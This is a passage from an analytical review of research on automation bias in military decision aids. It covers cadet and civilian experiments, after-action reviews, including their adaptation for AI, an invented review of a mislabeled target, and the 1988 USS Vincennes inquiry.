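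Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing how they had made a decision were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. When reviewers later reconstruct a decision, an analyst who sincerely recalls having seen a second source may be wrong, and they could discover the error only from a log of what was on the screen.

### When a little knowledge makes people follow the machine

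Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how much people already knew about AI and tested whether it affected their response to a machine's advice, whereas the simulator experiments gave people a task and a warning. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learnt to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few visible features and practised on five images with feedback. They then completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice from a team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

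Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' familiarity with AI, experience of it and factual knowledge into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Complete beginners are wary of the machine, people who know a little about AI defer to it, and the best informed are more selective.

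The survey compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone, so it cannot show how learning about AI changes one person's deference. People who choose to read about AI may also differ from others in many ways, such as their confidence with unfamiliar tasks. If the curve also describes how individuals change, a short literacy course could do harm by leaving a wary recruit with the amount of knowledge at which people defer most. That would be a problem for the many armed forces that have begun with general courses.

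The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. Switching is also not always an error, since someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. A separate analysis in the paper's appendix is therefore more informative. It covers people who did badly in practice and looks only at changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. As AI background rose, the share of changes in the right direction grew from about 50% to nearly 70%. Better-informed people seem to have been better at choosing when to take the advice, as well as less inclined to take it.

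Respondents' skill at the task also mattered. Those who got every practice image wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The harder rounds, which hid a feature and took away three seconds, raised switching by only about three percentage points. That is mild pressure, though, so we can infer little from the result about an analyst with a queue of targets and an impatient commander.

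### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The researchers thought cadets might defer to machines more, because officers learn to value speed and may know little about how AI fails, or less, because West Point teaches cadets about AI and they expect to depend on such tools in combat.

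The cadets deferred less than the civilians. They also paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser, which the civilians barely did. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (high confidence) and others as still in testing (low confidence). Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of high-confidence cases and 4.6% of low-confidence ones, while civilians did so in 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group.

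Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as justified confidence, meaning trust that follows evidence of a system's quality. Such trust is sensible in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description of the system carried no information about its accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the label. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not verify, like the claims in a manufacturer's brochure.

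The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not explain the difference. In its tables, civilians changed their answer in 23% of cases and cadets in 14%, but in its text the rates are 11.6% and 6.5%, about half as high. The most likely explanation is that the researchers divided the number of changes after AI advice by all rounds with advice, whether from AI or humans, and did the same for human advice. Each rate would then be about half its real size, and the two would add up to the overall rate. The civilian rates fit this, since 12.1% for AI advice and 11.1% for human advice add up to 23.2%. The cadet rates, 6.5% and 6.1%, add up to 12.6%, somewhat short of 14%, so this cannot be the whole explanation. If it is broadly right, the cadets' 8.5% and 4.6% should be nearer 17% and 9%, and the contrast between them would remain.

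How often people followed wrong advice from the AI matters more than how often they changed their minds, because changing one's mind is harmless if the advice is right. The researchers measured this using only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against the guide. Civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

The totals behind these figures are about what one would expect if they included every easy round with an AI adviser, whether the advice was right or wrong (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% is about 1,580). If so, the rates understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which there was no wrong advice to follow. A regression later in the paper uses only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and its predicted rates are about twice as high, at 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for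 cadets.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, according to the tables | 23% | 14% | All rounds with advice |
| Changed answer, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% | Not explained |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | Apparently all easy rounds with an AI adviser |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easy rounds in which the AI was wrong |
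| Did not follow right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% | Apparently all easy rounds with an AI adviser |

The bottom row is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, on which cadets appear no better than civilians at accepting good advice. The measure is too weak to support the conclusion Kahn and colleagues draw, that whatever protects cadets against automation bias does not protect them against aversion. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, they failed to "follow" it in 229 of roughly 258, or 89%. A figure that high is plausible only if it includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. They concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own judgement.

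The experiment did not measure errors of omission, because respondents could not correct themselves in the rounds without advice. Its encouraging result therefore applies only to errors of commission, which training had already reduced in Skitka's students.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training works. Kahn and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, writing that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use more likely but that they cannot prove it. Cadets and civilians did differ in the data, but the cause is unclear.

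Cadets choose to apply to West Point and the academy selects among them, so attendance is not randomly assigned. Of the cadets in the survey, 72% were men and 59% had a background in science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. The cadets attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Any of these differences could affect how people treat advice.

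Skill at the task is the most obvious rival explanation. During practice, before any adviser appeared, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. The adviser was right about half the time, so a typical cadet was better off ignoring it, while a typical civilian lost little on average by following it. Neither group knew this, but people who can do a task usually know that they can. The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they recognised the aircraft.

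Kahn and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians'. This is some evidence that something specific to the cadets explains the gap. But five practice images measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for practice scores removes only part of the influence of skill. The cadets' result also rests on a total of 20 errors.

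In the same regression, AI background had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, one would expect people with more AI knowledge to make fewer errors, including among the civilians. The regression tests only for a straight-line relationship and would miss a curve like the one in the nine-country survey. Even so, it does not link the cadets' advantage to what they had learnt about AI. General military training in making decisions under pressure might explain the gap, and so might selection.

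Another difficulty is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, chatbots came into everyday use and many people saw one make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft is no easier than it was and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is right but does not address whether people have become warier of machines that sound confident. On the second, they accept that greater exposure since 2022 accounts for some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of the later date, since neither group was surveyed in both years.

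Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Both statements are fair. The experiment gives little idea of how well a sergeant would validate targets after a two-day course instead of four years at West Point.

### Cadets who ignored the labels

An experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 came closer to the work of someone watching a video feed. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers. Each played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and the gunner had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed gunners to fire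 only if they positively identified hostile intent. The stranger had a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and some had none.

Cadets did about as well with wrong labels as with right ones or none, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and colleagues note that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume that soldiers will take it into account, but the cadets in this experiment seem to have relied on their own eyes.

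This is reassuring about automation bias, but in one of the two series of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. An accurate label on the camera might have helped them, but it had no detectable effect. That would be consistent with algorithm aversion, though the cadets had no record of the labels' accuracy to help them judge whether to trust them.

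The experiment was also too small for its finding of "no significant difference" to rule out moderate effects. In the second series, at higher video resolution, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. This is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a threefold increase in the odds of a right decision, relative to the average over all the label conditions.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that a warning may explain the result, since they had told the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate. It can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students heard a similar warning and followed 65% of the wrong directives. The difference between the tasks probably matters more. The Australian cadets watched one scene with nothing else to do, and the label sat beside an object they were already looking at. The students had to attend to a joystick, a map and four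 gauges, and the monitor directed their attention. An analyst with one video and no queue is in a similar position to the cadets, but one with a dozen feeds and a deadline is much closer to the students.

### What officers say, and what a trial would need

Surveys of attitudes add a little evidence. In 2024, Lushenko and Sparrow asked US cadets about AI in future wars. Lushenko followed in 2025 with a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judged hypothetical cases that differed in several features at once. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The cadets in their own study were similar. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians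 on balance agreed.

Such answers are useful to anyone deciding how to introduce a tool, but they are poor evidence of what the same officers would do at a console. Skitka's students underestimated the monitor but still followed it, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew the correct rule. In the West Point regression, stated beliefs about AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice.

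A randomised trial at a military academy could separate the effect of training from that of selection, and it need not be very large. Suppose untrained cadets follow 8% of wrong recommendations and a good course would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 550 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At West Point, each cadet met only about one wrong recommendation from the AI in the easy rounds, so the study would need some 500 cadets per group. With six planted errors per person, fewer than 100 cadets per group would be enough, or perhaps 150 to allow for the tendency of one person's errors to be correlated. The West Point course had 529 cadets. The academy could teach half of them before the test and the other half afterwards, so that nobody would miss the training.

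## After-action review and the tests of it

Training can cover only the errors that instructors already know about. After-action reviews are meant to find the rest by having the people involved in an event work out what happened and what to change. The US Army developed the method for exercises in the 1970s. Almost all the evidence for it comes from reviews of what people did, not of what software recommended.

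### Origins in Army training

Before the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a mock battle. They judged an assault by factors like the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and the senior umpire later lectured the unit on its mistakes. Soldiers resented these lectures and often did not believe them because they rested on opinion, according to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history published by the Army's behavioural research institute.

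During the Second World War, the military historian S. L. A. Marshall grew frustrated with official records and found he could reconstruct a battle better by questioning the soldiers as a group straight after it. Army historians held more than 2,000 of these group interviews in Europe alone.

The Army also needed an objective way to tell who had shot whom. In an exercise system introduced in 1973, soldiers wore numbers on their helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To claim a hit, a soldier read an opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. After early trials of such systems, soldiers chose to meet and work out what had happened. Lasers later replaced the telescopes, and networked simulators recorded each vehicle's position, speed and gun direction almost continuously.

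The Army's researchers found that these training programmes worked, but did not evaluate the reviews separately, so the benefit might have come from the discussions or just from more realistic shooting. The method had been in use for more than 30 years when *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011) still described investigations of its effectiveness as "few and anecdotal".

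### The procedure, step by step

Morrison and Meliza describe the procedure in the Army's 1993 training circular. A review takes 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, about an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion.

A trainer from outside the unit who observed the exercise usually leads the review. Before the exercise, the leader decides what data to collect, and afterwards chooses what to show. For example, if only two of a platoon's four tanks fired in a 15-minute engagement, a table of rounds fired by each tank would show this at a glance, while viewers of a replay would have to watch all of it to find out.

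The leader then sets the ground rules. The soldiers do most of the talking, the leader asks open questions, and the purpose is to learn. The U.S. Army Research Institute describes the intended atmosphere as "objective and non-punitive". This matters because people who fear punishment become defensive and share less information.

Next, the group restates what was supposed to happen according to the mission, the commander's plan and the relevant doctrine. In a fictional example from Morrison and Meliza, one tank platoon was supposed to cover another as it crossed open ground. The plan only implied this task, so the group had to agree that the task existed before anyone could call the lack of cover a failure.

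The group then uses recordings and several people's accounts to establish the actual result. The enemy had destroyed the second platoon in the open, and the first had reached its firing position late. In live exercises, the soldiers who played the enemy may also attend, because they know what they could see and whom they hit. Bliss and colleagues recommend showing recordings of the action and having team members check one another's accounts to prevent false memories.

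The group discusses causes only after agreeing on the facts. The first platoon may have taken a wrong turning, or the plan may have let the second set off without confirming that the first was in place. These problems have different remedies, so the review is incomplete if the group concludes only that "they were late".

Finally, the group decides what to change. In the example, the unit picks a way to coordinate covering fire with movement and uses it next time. Each change should have a date and a named person responsible for it, since a lesson is easily forgotten when everyone shares responsibility for it.

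Actual reviews differ a good deal from this outline. Bliss and colleagues note that facilitators vary in philosophy and in skill at drawing people out. Two units that both report holding reviews may have done different things.

### The effect on later performance

The best evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with a total size of 2,136. They counted a session as a debrief only if participants took an active part, the purpose was to improve rather than judge, the discussion covered specific events, and the information came from more than one source. The average session lasted about 18 minutes.

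Debriefs raised performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which is easy to misread as a 25% rise in scores. The percentages in their tables match a conversion from d to percentile rank. The average debriefed participant does better than about 75% of the comparison group, 25 percentage points above the middle. If tank crews hit an average of 50 targets with a standard deviation of 10, for example, a d of 0.67 would mean 6.7 more hits, a gain of 13%.

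Three samples had far larger effects than the rest, at 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. Without them the average falls to 0.54, and most of the differences between types of debrief shrink or disappear.

| Type of debrief or study | Samples | d, all samples | d, without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Compared with a separate group | 17 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Compared with the same people beforehand | 29 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
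| Simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With video or other electronic aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Team debrief aimed at the team, team performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief aimed at the team, individual performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

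The second and third rows help rule out practice as the explanation. People usually do better at a second attempt even if they haven't discussed the first, which could inflate before-and-after comparisons. But the studies with a separate comparison group found about the same effect, though many of them did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Debriefs worked about as well in real work as in simulations, but only six samples tested this. More than half of the samples (28) came from medicine. The advantage of a facilitator is also uncertain because only two samples lacked one. Studies using objective measures found a smaller effect (0.58) than those using people's ratings (1.07), as one might expect when raters know who was debriefed.

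Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*. They found an effect size (d) of 0.79, a little higher than the earlier estimate, but their figure covers several measures of training success, not just task performance. Reviews consistently worked better when they were matched to the individual or the team and when they used objective records of what people had done. Highly structured reviews worked better than loose ones in the military, but structure made little difference in healthcare.

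The two meta-analyses disagree about recordings, which made no clear difference in the earlier one. Keiser and Arthur, who had more studies, found that the effects depend on how the features of a review are combined. Reviews led by the participants did especially well when they used objective records, perhaps because a recording helps settle arguments about the facts, which a facilitator might otherwise have to do. That would be useful to a targeting cell in the field, which is unlikely to have an outside trainer.

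Cradick's 2014 master's thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, found the method ineffective overall at improving performance in college discussion groups. Studies with such results often go unpublished, and only two of the 31 studies in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 analysis were unpublished. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli checked for publication bias and found no sign of it, but could not rule it out.

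Debriefs probably help people perform better when they repeat a task, but it is less clear that they help people catch a decision aid's errors. A tank crew can see that it arrived late and leave earlier next time. An analyst who approved a wrong label may not find out, and the next wrong label may look quite different.

### When one participant is a machine

Marshall's method depends on witnesses. A platoon leader can explain why the platoon was late, and colleagues can challenge the account. With an image-recognition model, reviewers have only the output and whatever the system recorded. Someone who maintains the software can attend the review, but they may know how engineers built the model without knowing why it classified a particular truck as a launcher.

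Screens also make an exercise harder to observe. Morrison and Meliza noticed this in 1999, when Army units were moving from radio to digital messages. Observers could listen to a radio network but could not watch the screens in every vehicle, so they had less material for the review. A decision aid puts more information on those screens, and unless the system saves what each user saw, reviewers have to rely on memory.

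Soldiers can leave an after-action review intending to do something differently, but the software does not learn from the discussion and will repeat its mistake unless its developers change it. The review therefore has to produce a finding that the developers can use, and users need a way to work around the fault in the meantime.

In one respect, a machine is a better subject for review than a person, because an engineer can give a saved model the same image again, or change one detail, and see what happens. A person can't be retested this way because they remember the first attempt.

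Researchers have paid little attention to technology used in the after-action review itself. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covered 113 after-action reviews from 91 studies and found that technology mostly supported other parts of the process, such as the task people performed beforehand.

### After-Action Review for AI

A group at Oregon State University has adapted after-action review for judging an AI system. *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 11 students. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second study with 22 more.

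The students reviewed a game built in StarCraft II, a war-strategy video game. Two AI players fought along two lanes, each trying to destroy one of the other's bases. In each round, each player bought troops without knowing what the other was buying. Each of the three troop types was strong against one of the other two and weak against the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. The students knew this kind of game, and those in the first study had taken no classes in AI.

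A facilitator first explained the rules and the AI's objective. The student then went through a cycle of questions, which in the first study came after every third round:

1. What do you think should happen next?
2. What actually happened? (The student answered after watching the rounds.)
3. Why did it happen? The student wrote down anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and only then saw the AI's explanation.
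4. Would you allow the AI to make these decisions on your behalf, and what would you change?

The explanation was a tree diagram showing the AI's best options, the enemy's likely replies and the game states the AI predicted would follow, each with an estimated value. At the end, students filled in a questionnaire about the whole process.

Many students in the first study said that the questions kept their thinking organised, and one said that the questions directed attention to the right things. Only one student found them unhelpful, because he or she believed that experience with such games was enough. The questions also drew out different kinds of thinking, including predictions, causes and improvements, partly because of how they were worded, since people tend to answer a "why" question with a reason.

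Predicting first seems to have been particularly useful. Dodge and colleagues suggest that it made students work out their own explanation before they saw the AI's. It should also make it harder for people to persuade themselves afterwards that they had expected the outcome. A targeting unit could likewise have analysts write down what they see in an image before the software's label appears.

In the second study, half the students saw the full explanation tree, and the rest saw only the AI's options and their values, without the predicted future. Students with the full tree made 48 observations, inferences and fault reports that drew on the explanation, against 20 for the others. In their four fault reports, students with the short version only disagreed with the AI's strategy, for instance by asking why it hadn't spent all its money. Some students with the full tree could identify a specific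 wrong prediction, such as an attack that the AI had predicted in the bottom lane but that came in the top lane.

This suggests that reviewers of a decision aid should look for predictions they can check against what happened, such as "the vehicle will still be there in an hour." They can't check an output like "priority score 0.87" this way.

Students also read too much into the explanations. Several were certain that the AI had a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead. Some with more experience of strategy games challenged the values in the diagram, while less experienced students seemed more inclined to accept them. Others asked where the numbers came from, which the diagram did not show. In the second study, students could expand the diagram to see more, but 10 of the 21 whose screens the researchers could analyse only panned and zoomed,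 which suggests that about half of a review tool's users may see only what it shows by default.

The studies can't show how much the procedure helped, because nobody assessed the AI without it. Dodge and colleagues also acknowledge that they examined the depth and breadth of students' understanding but learnt little about its accuracy. A student could give well-organised answers that were wrong. The students also only watched the AI, whereas members of a targeting cell act on the software's advice and have to review their own reliance on it as well as its errors.

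### A replay with a chatbot

Gu, Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have built a tool for reviewing work that people and AI do together. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2024), they call this process "after-action explanation". Their test task is to build a house in the video game Minecraft within 15 minutes, with an AI teammate that gathers materials.

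After the task, the user sees two synchronised videos, one from the user's viewpoint and one from the AI's, with markers at the points where the AI made a decision. A chat window beside them connects the user to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The user might notice the AI still chopping wood when there is already enough for the whole house, and ask why. GPT-4 answers without seeing the video, using a log of events, a document describing the mission and how the AI works, and the time at which the user paused the replay.

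The tool's value depends heavily on the log. One of the two AI teammates follows a decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules, and its log records which branch was active at each event. GPT-4 can look up the reason for the chopping in that log, and the user can check the answer there. The other teammate uses a language model to turn the user's requests into actions. Its log contains the conversation and the commands, which show what it did but not what produced the choice. Newer military decision aids are more like the second teammate.

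Gu and colleagues did not test the tool on users. They propose an experiment in which people would build three houses, with or without a review after each one. The researchers would introduce random faults into the AI's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people could identify them. Because the researchers would know the true fault, they could measure whether reviewers reached the right explanation. The Oregon State studies did not measure this.

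### An invented review of a wrong recommendation

Suppose a unit is taking part in an exercise in which it is meant to strike only missile launchers. A drone films a water tanker beside a warehouse at sunset, and the software labels it a missile launcher with a score of 94%. An analyst accepts the label after six seconds, and a lawyer and a commander approve the strike from the same image. The exercise controllers then reveal that the target was a tanker. In its review, the unit asks about five possible sources of the error.

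| Source | Questions |
|---|---|
| Data | Which image did the software use, and how old was it? What other images were available? |
| Model | Which version was running? Does it repeat the mistake on this image and on similar ones? |
| Display | What was on the analyst's screen, and what took extra clicks to find? |
| User | What did the analyst look at, and what had the training course covered? |
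| Tempo | How many recommendations were waiting, and how long did each one get? |

The image was sharp and only 20 seconds old. Four minutes earlier, another drone had filmed the vehicle from the side, where its water tank was obvious, but the software had not shown anyone that footage.

An engineer runs the same version of the model on the saved image and gets the same label. She then tries 40 other pictures of tankers taken at midday and 40 taken at sunset. The model mislabels two of the midday tankers as launchers (5%) and 14 of the sunset ones (35%). The mistake is therefore part of a pattern, and the model will repeat it.

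A saved copy of the screen shows the yellow box and the score, with no warning about low light. The side view was two clicks away. The analyst remembers opening it, but the log shows that he did not. His training course had covered decoys but not tankers.

In the ten minutes before the error, the analyst received 31 recommendations, or one every 19 seconds. That morning, when he received ten in ten minutes, he had opened a second image for seven of them, so he knew how to check but stopped when the queue grew.

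Everyone in the room now knows that the vehicle was a tanker, so the mistake looks obvious. To find out whether it was obvious at the time, the reviewers show the image to three groups of eight analysts from another unit. Seven of the eight who see it without a label doubt that it is a launcher. Six of the eight who see the label and can take their time doubt it, but only two of the eight who see the label and have six seconds do. The groups are too small to give precise rates, but the pattern suggests that most analysts would have made the same mistake in that queue, and that replacing this analyst would achieve little.

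The reviewers also look at 20 recommendations that the analyst rejected during the same hour, and find that six pointed to real launchers. If they had looked only at the tanker, they might have told him to be more suspicious, and he would have rejected even more launchers.

The review ends with four changes. The developers will add sunset images to the training data, the display team will put the second view beside the first, the instructors will teach the tanker case, and the operations officer will bring in another analyst when the queue passes a set length. Each change has a date and a test. For the display, the test is to show the new layout to analysts who haven't seen the image and give them six seconds.

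After a real strike, the reviewers might never learn that the vehicle was a tanker. They would also have to ask about the people beside it. A criminal or disciplinary inquiry might make the analyst unwilling to talk.

### Whether the explanation is the real cause

A serious objection to this kind of review is that an explanation produced afterwards may not describe what caused the output. Gu and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers used language models to explain a robot's behaviour from its logs. One found significant accuracy problems, and the other found the explanations clear but not consistently accurate. In another study they cite, users preferred explanations written by a language model to rule-based ones. A review that relied on such a tool could satisfy everyone involved while identifying the wrong cause, and the developers would then fix the wrong part of the system.

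The Oregon State diagrams were less prone to this problem because they showed part of the AI's actual calculation. But they left out most of the options it had evaluated, and students still inferred plans that did not exist, so even an accurate explanation can mislead people if it is incomplete.

Reviewers can treat a chatbot's explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose the chatbot says the model labeled a truck as a launcher because of a long tube on the back. Reviewers can check the log to see whether the image contained such a tube. If it did, an engineer can edit the tube out and run the model again. If the score stays at 94%, the tube was not necessary for the label. If the score falls to 30% when she instead removes the long evening shadow, the shadow is a much better explanation for the label.

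These tests can miss features that matter. If the tube and the shadow are each enough to produce the output, removing either one alone will change nothing, and both will seem irrelevant. Editing an image can also create something unlike anything in the training data, so that the edit itself changes the output. Trying several kinds of edit and photographing a real tanker at different times of day is better than relying on a single edit. Even then, the tests show which features the output depends on but may not reveal every step that led to it.

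Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. If a planning tool recommends a strike in 60 of 100 identical runs, any one recommendation is partly due to chance. Reviewers would then have to ask what makes the recommendation more or less frequent, and test a suspected cause by comparing many runs with and without it.

None of this is possible unless the system saved the input, the settings and the model version at the time. If the supplier has since replaced the model and kept no copy, a rerun tests the new software, and reviewers cannot check a plausible explanation of what the old model did.

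## Accident inquiries before today's AI tools

Official accident inquiries usually have more time, more technical help and better records than a unit reviewing its own work. Three sets of inquiries examined cases in which crews using automated equipment killed the wrong people. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Unlike newer decision aids, this equipment did not learn from data, but its users also had to judge when to rely on it.

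### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civil airlines shared the airfield with the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship tracked the Airbus for seven minutes, warned it repeatedly by radio and then hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

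The ship's Aegis combat system combined data from radar and other sensors and displayed them on consoles and large screens. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and Navy analysts extracted data from the system's tapes for him. His findings form the main part of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes contradict the crew's report of the engagement on almost every important point.

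| Around the time of firing | Aegis data | Crew's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | No identification | F-14 |
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The F-14 label came from a transponder reading. A transponder answers radio queries with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. A crew member queried the Airbus with a separate device whose listening area did not follow the aircraft. He left the listening area set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and the device picked up a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen, so the crew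 member's mistake appeared alongside the ship's radar data.

The large screens could not show altitude in real time, though Fogarty considered it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Smaller readouts on individual consoles did show it. In their radio warnings to the Airbus, the crew read out rising altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. But in the last minute, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

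Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the petty officer read out the falling range and others mistook it for altitude. The 7,800-foot reading was real, but the Airbus was at that height while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

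In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew overruled it. The West Point paper, also by Kahn and colleagues, repeats this account and uses the crew's supposed rejection of a correct identification to illustrate algorithm aversion.

The inquiry does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The ship's radar operators could not determine even the size of a contact. Following standing instructions, an operator first labeled the track "unknown-assumed enemy". A steady climb and a Mode III code were consistent with an airliner, but a fighter can also climb and send a Mode III code.

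The Vincennes case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues are right that Aegis had the correct altitude, and Fogarty thought that a captain who relied only on the system's data might not have fired. But nobody on the ship considered a machine's recommendation and rejected it. The adviser did not look at his readout, and the man who announced the F-14 trusted a machine's reading too much.

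The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of its crew saw a Mode III code and a rising altitude and concluded it was an airliner. They remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of how far away it would pass. So people could reach the right conclusion from the data, but those aboard the Sides were not fighting a gun battle while the aircraft flew straight at them.

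Vincennes was in the Navy's highest state of readiness when its orders came in April 1988, but it deployed early and missed two exercises for ships bound for the Gulf. The officer who was supposed to coordinate air defence had not finished qualifying for the post. The petty officer who called out the altitudes thought him weak and took the lead himself. Fogarty still judged the ship's training adequate.

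The crew had picked out attackers among ordinary air traffic in one exercise off the Philippines, but Fogarty wanted the whole fleet to practice it. He suggested that during live missile exercises, some target drones fly like airliners, with matching transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. This would test a crew's ability to hold fire as well as to shoot.

He also recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. A less redacted copy from the U.S. Department of Defense shows that General George Crist, the head of Central Command, also promised to change guidance that labelled "all" tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crist rejected Fogarty's new wording for radio warnings, which would have addressed an aircraft by its transponder code, because he considered the task force's own revision adequate.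 The Secretary of Defense approved the report, with these amendments, less than seven weeks after the shootdown, too early for it to show whether the new displays reached the ships or helped their crews.

Nobody was punished in the end. Fogarty recommended no punishment, but Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe objected that such a letter is supposed to be a private lesson, which the publicity made nearly impossible. The Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw the letter.

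### The Patriot shootdowns

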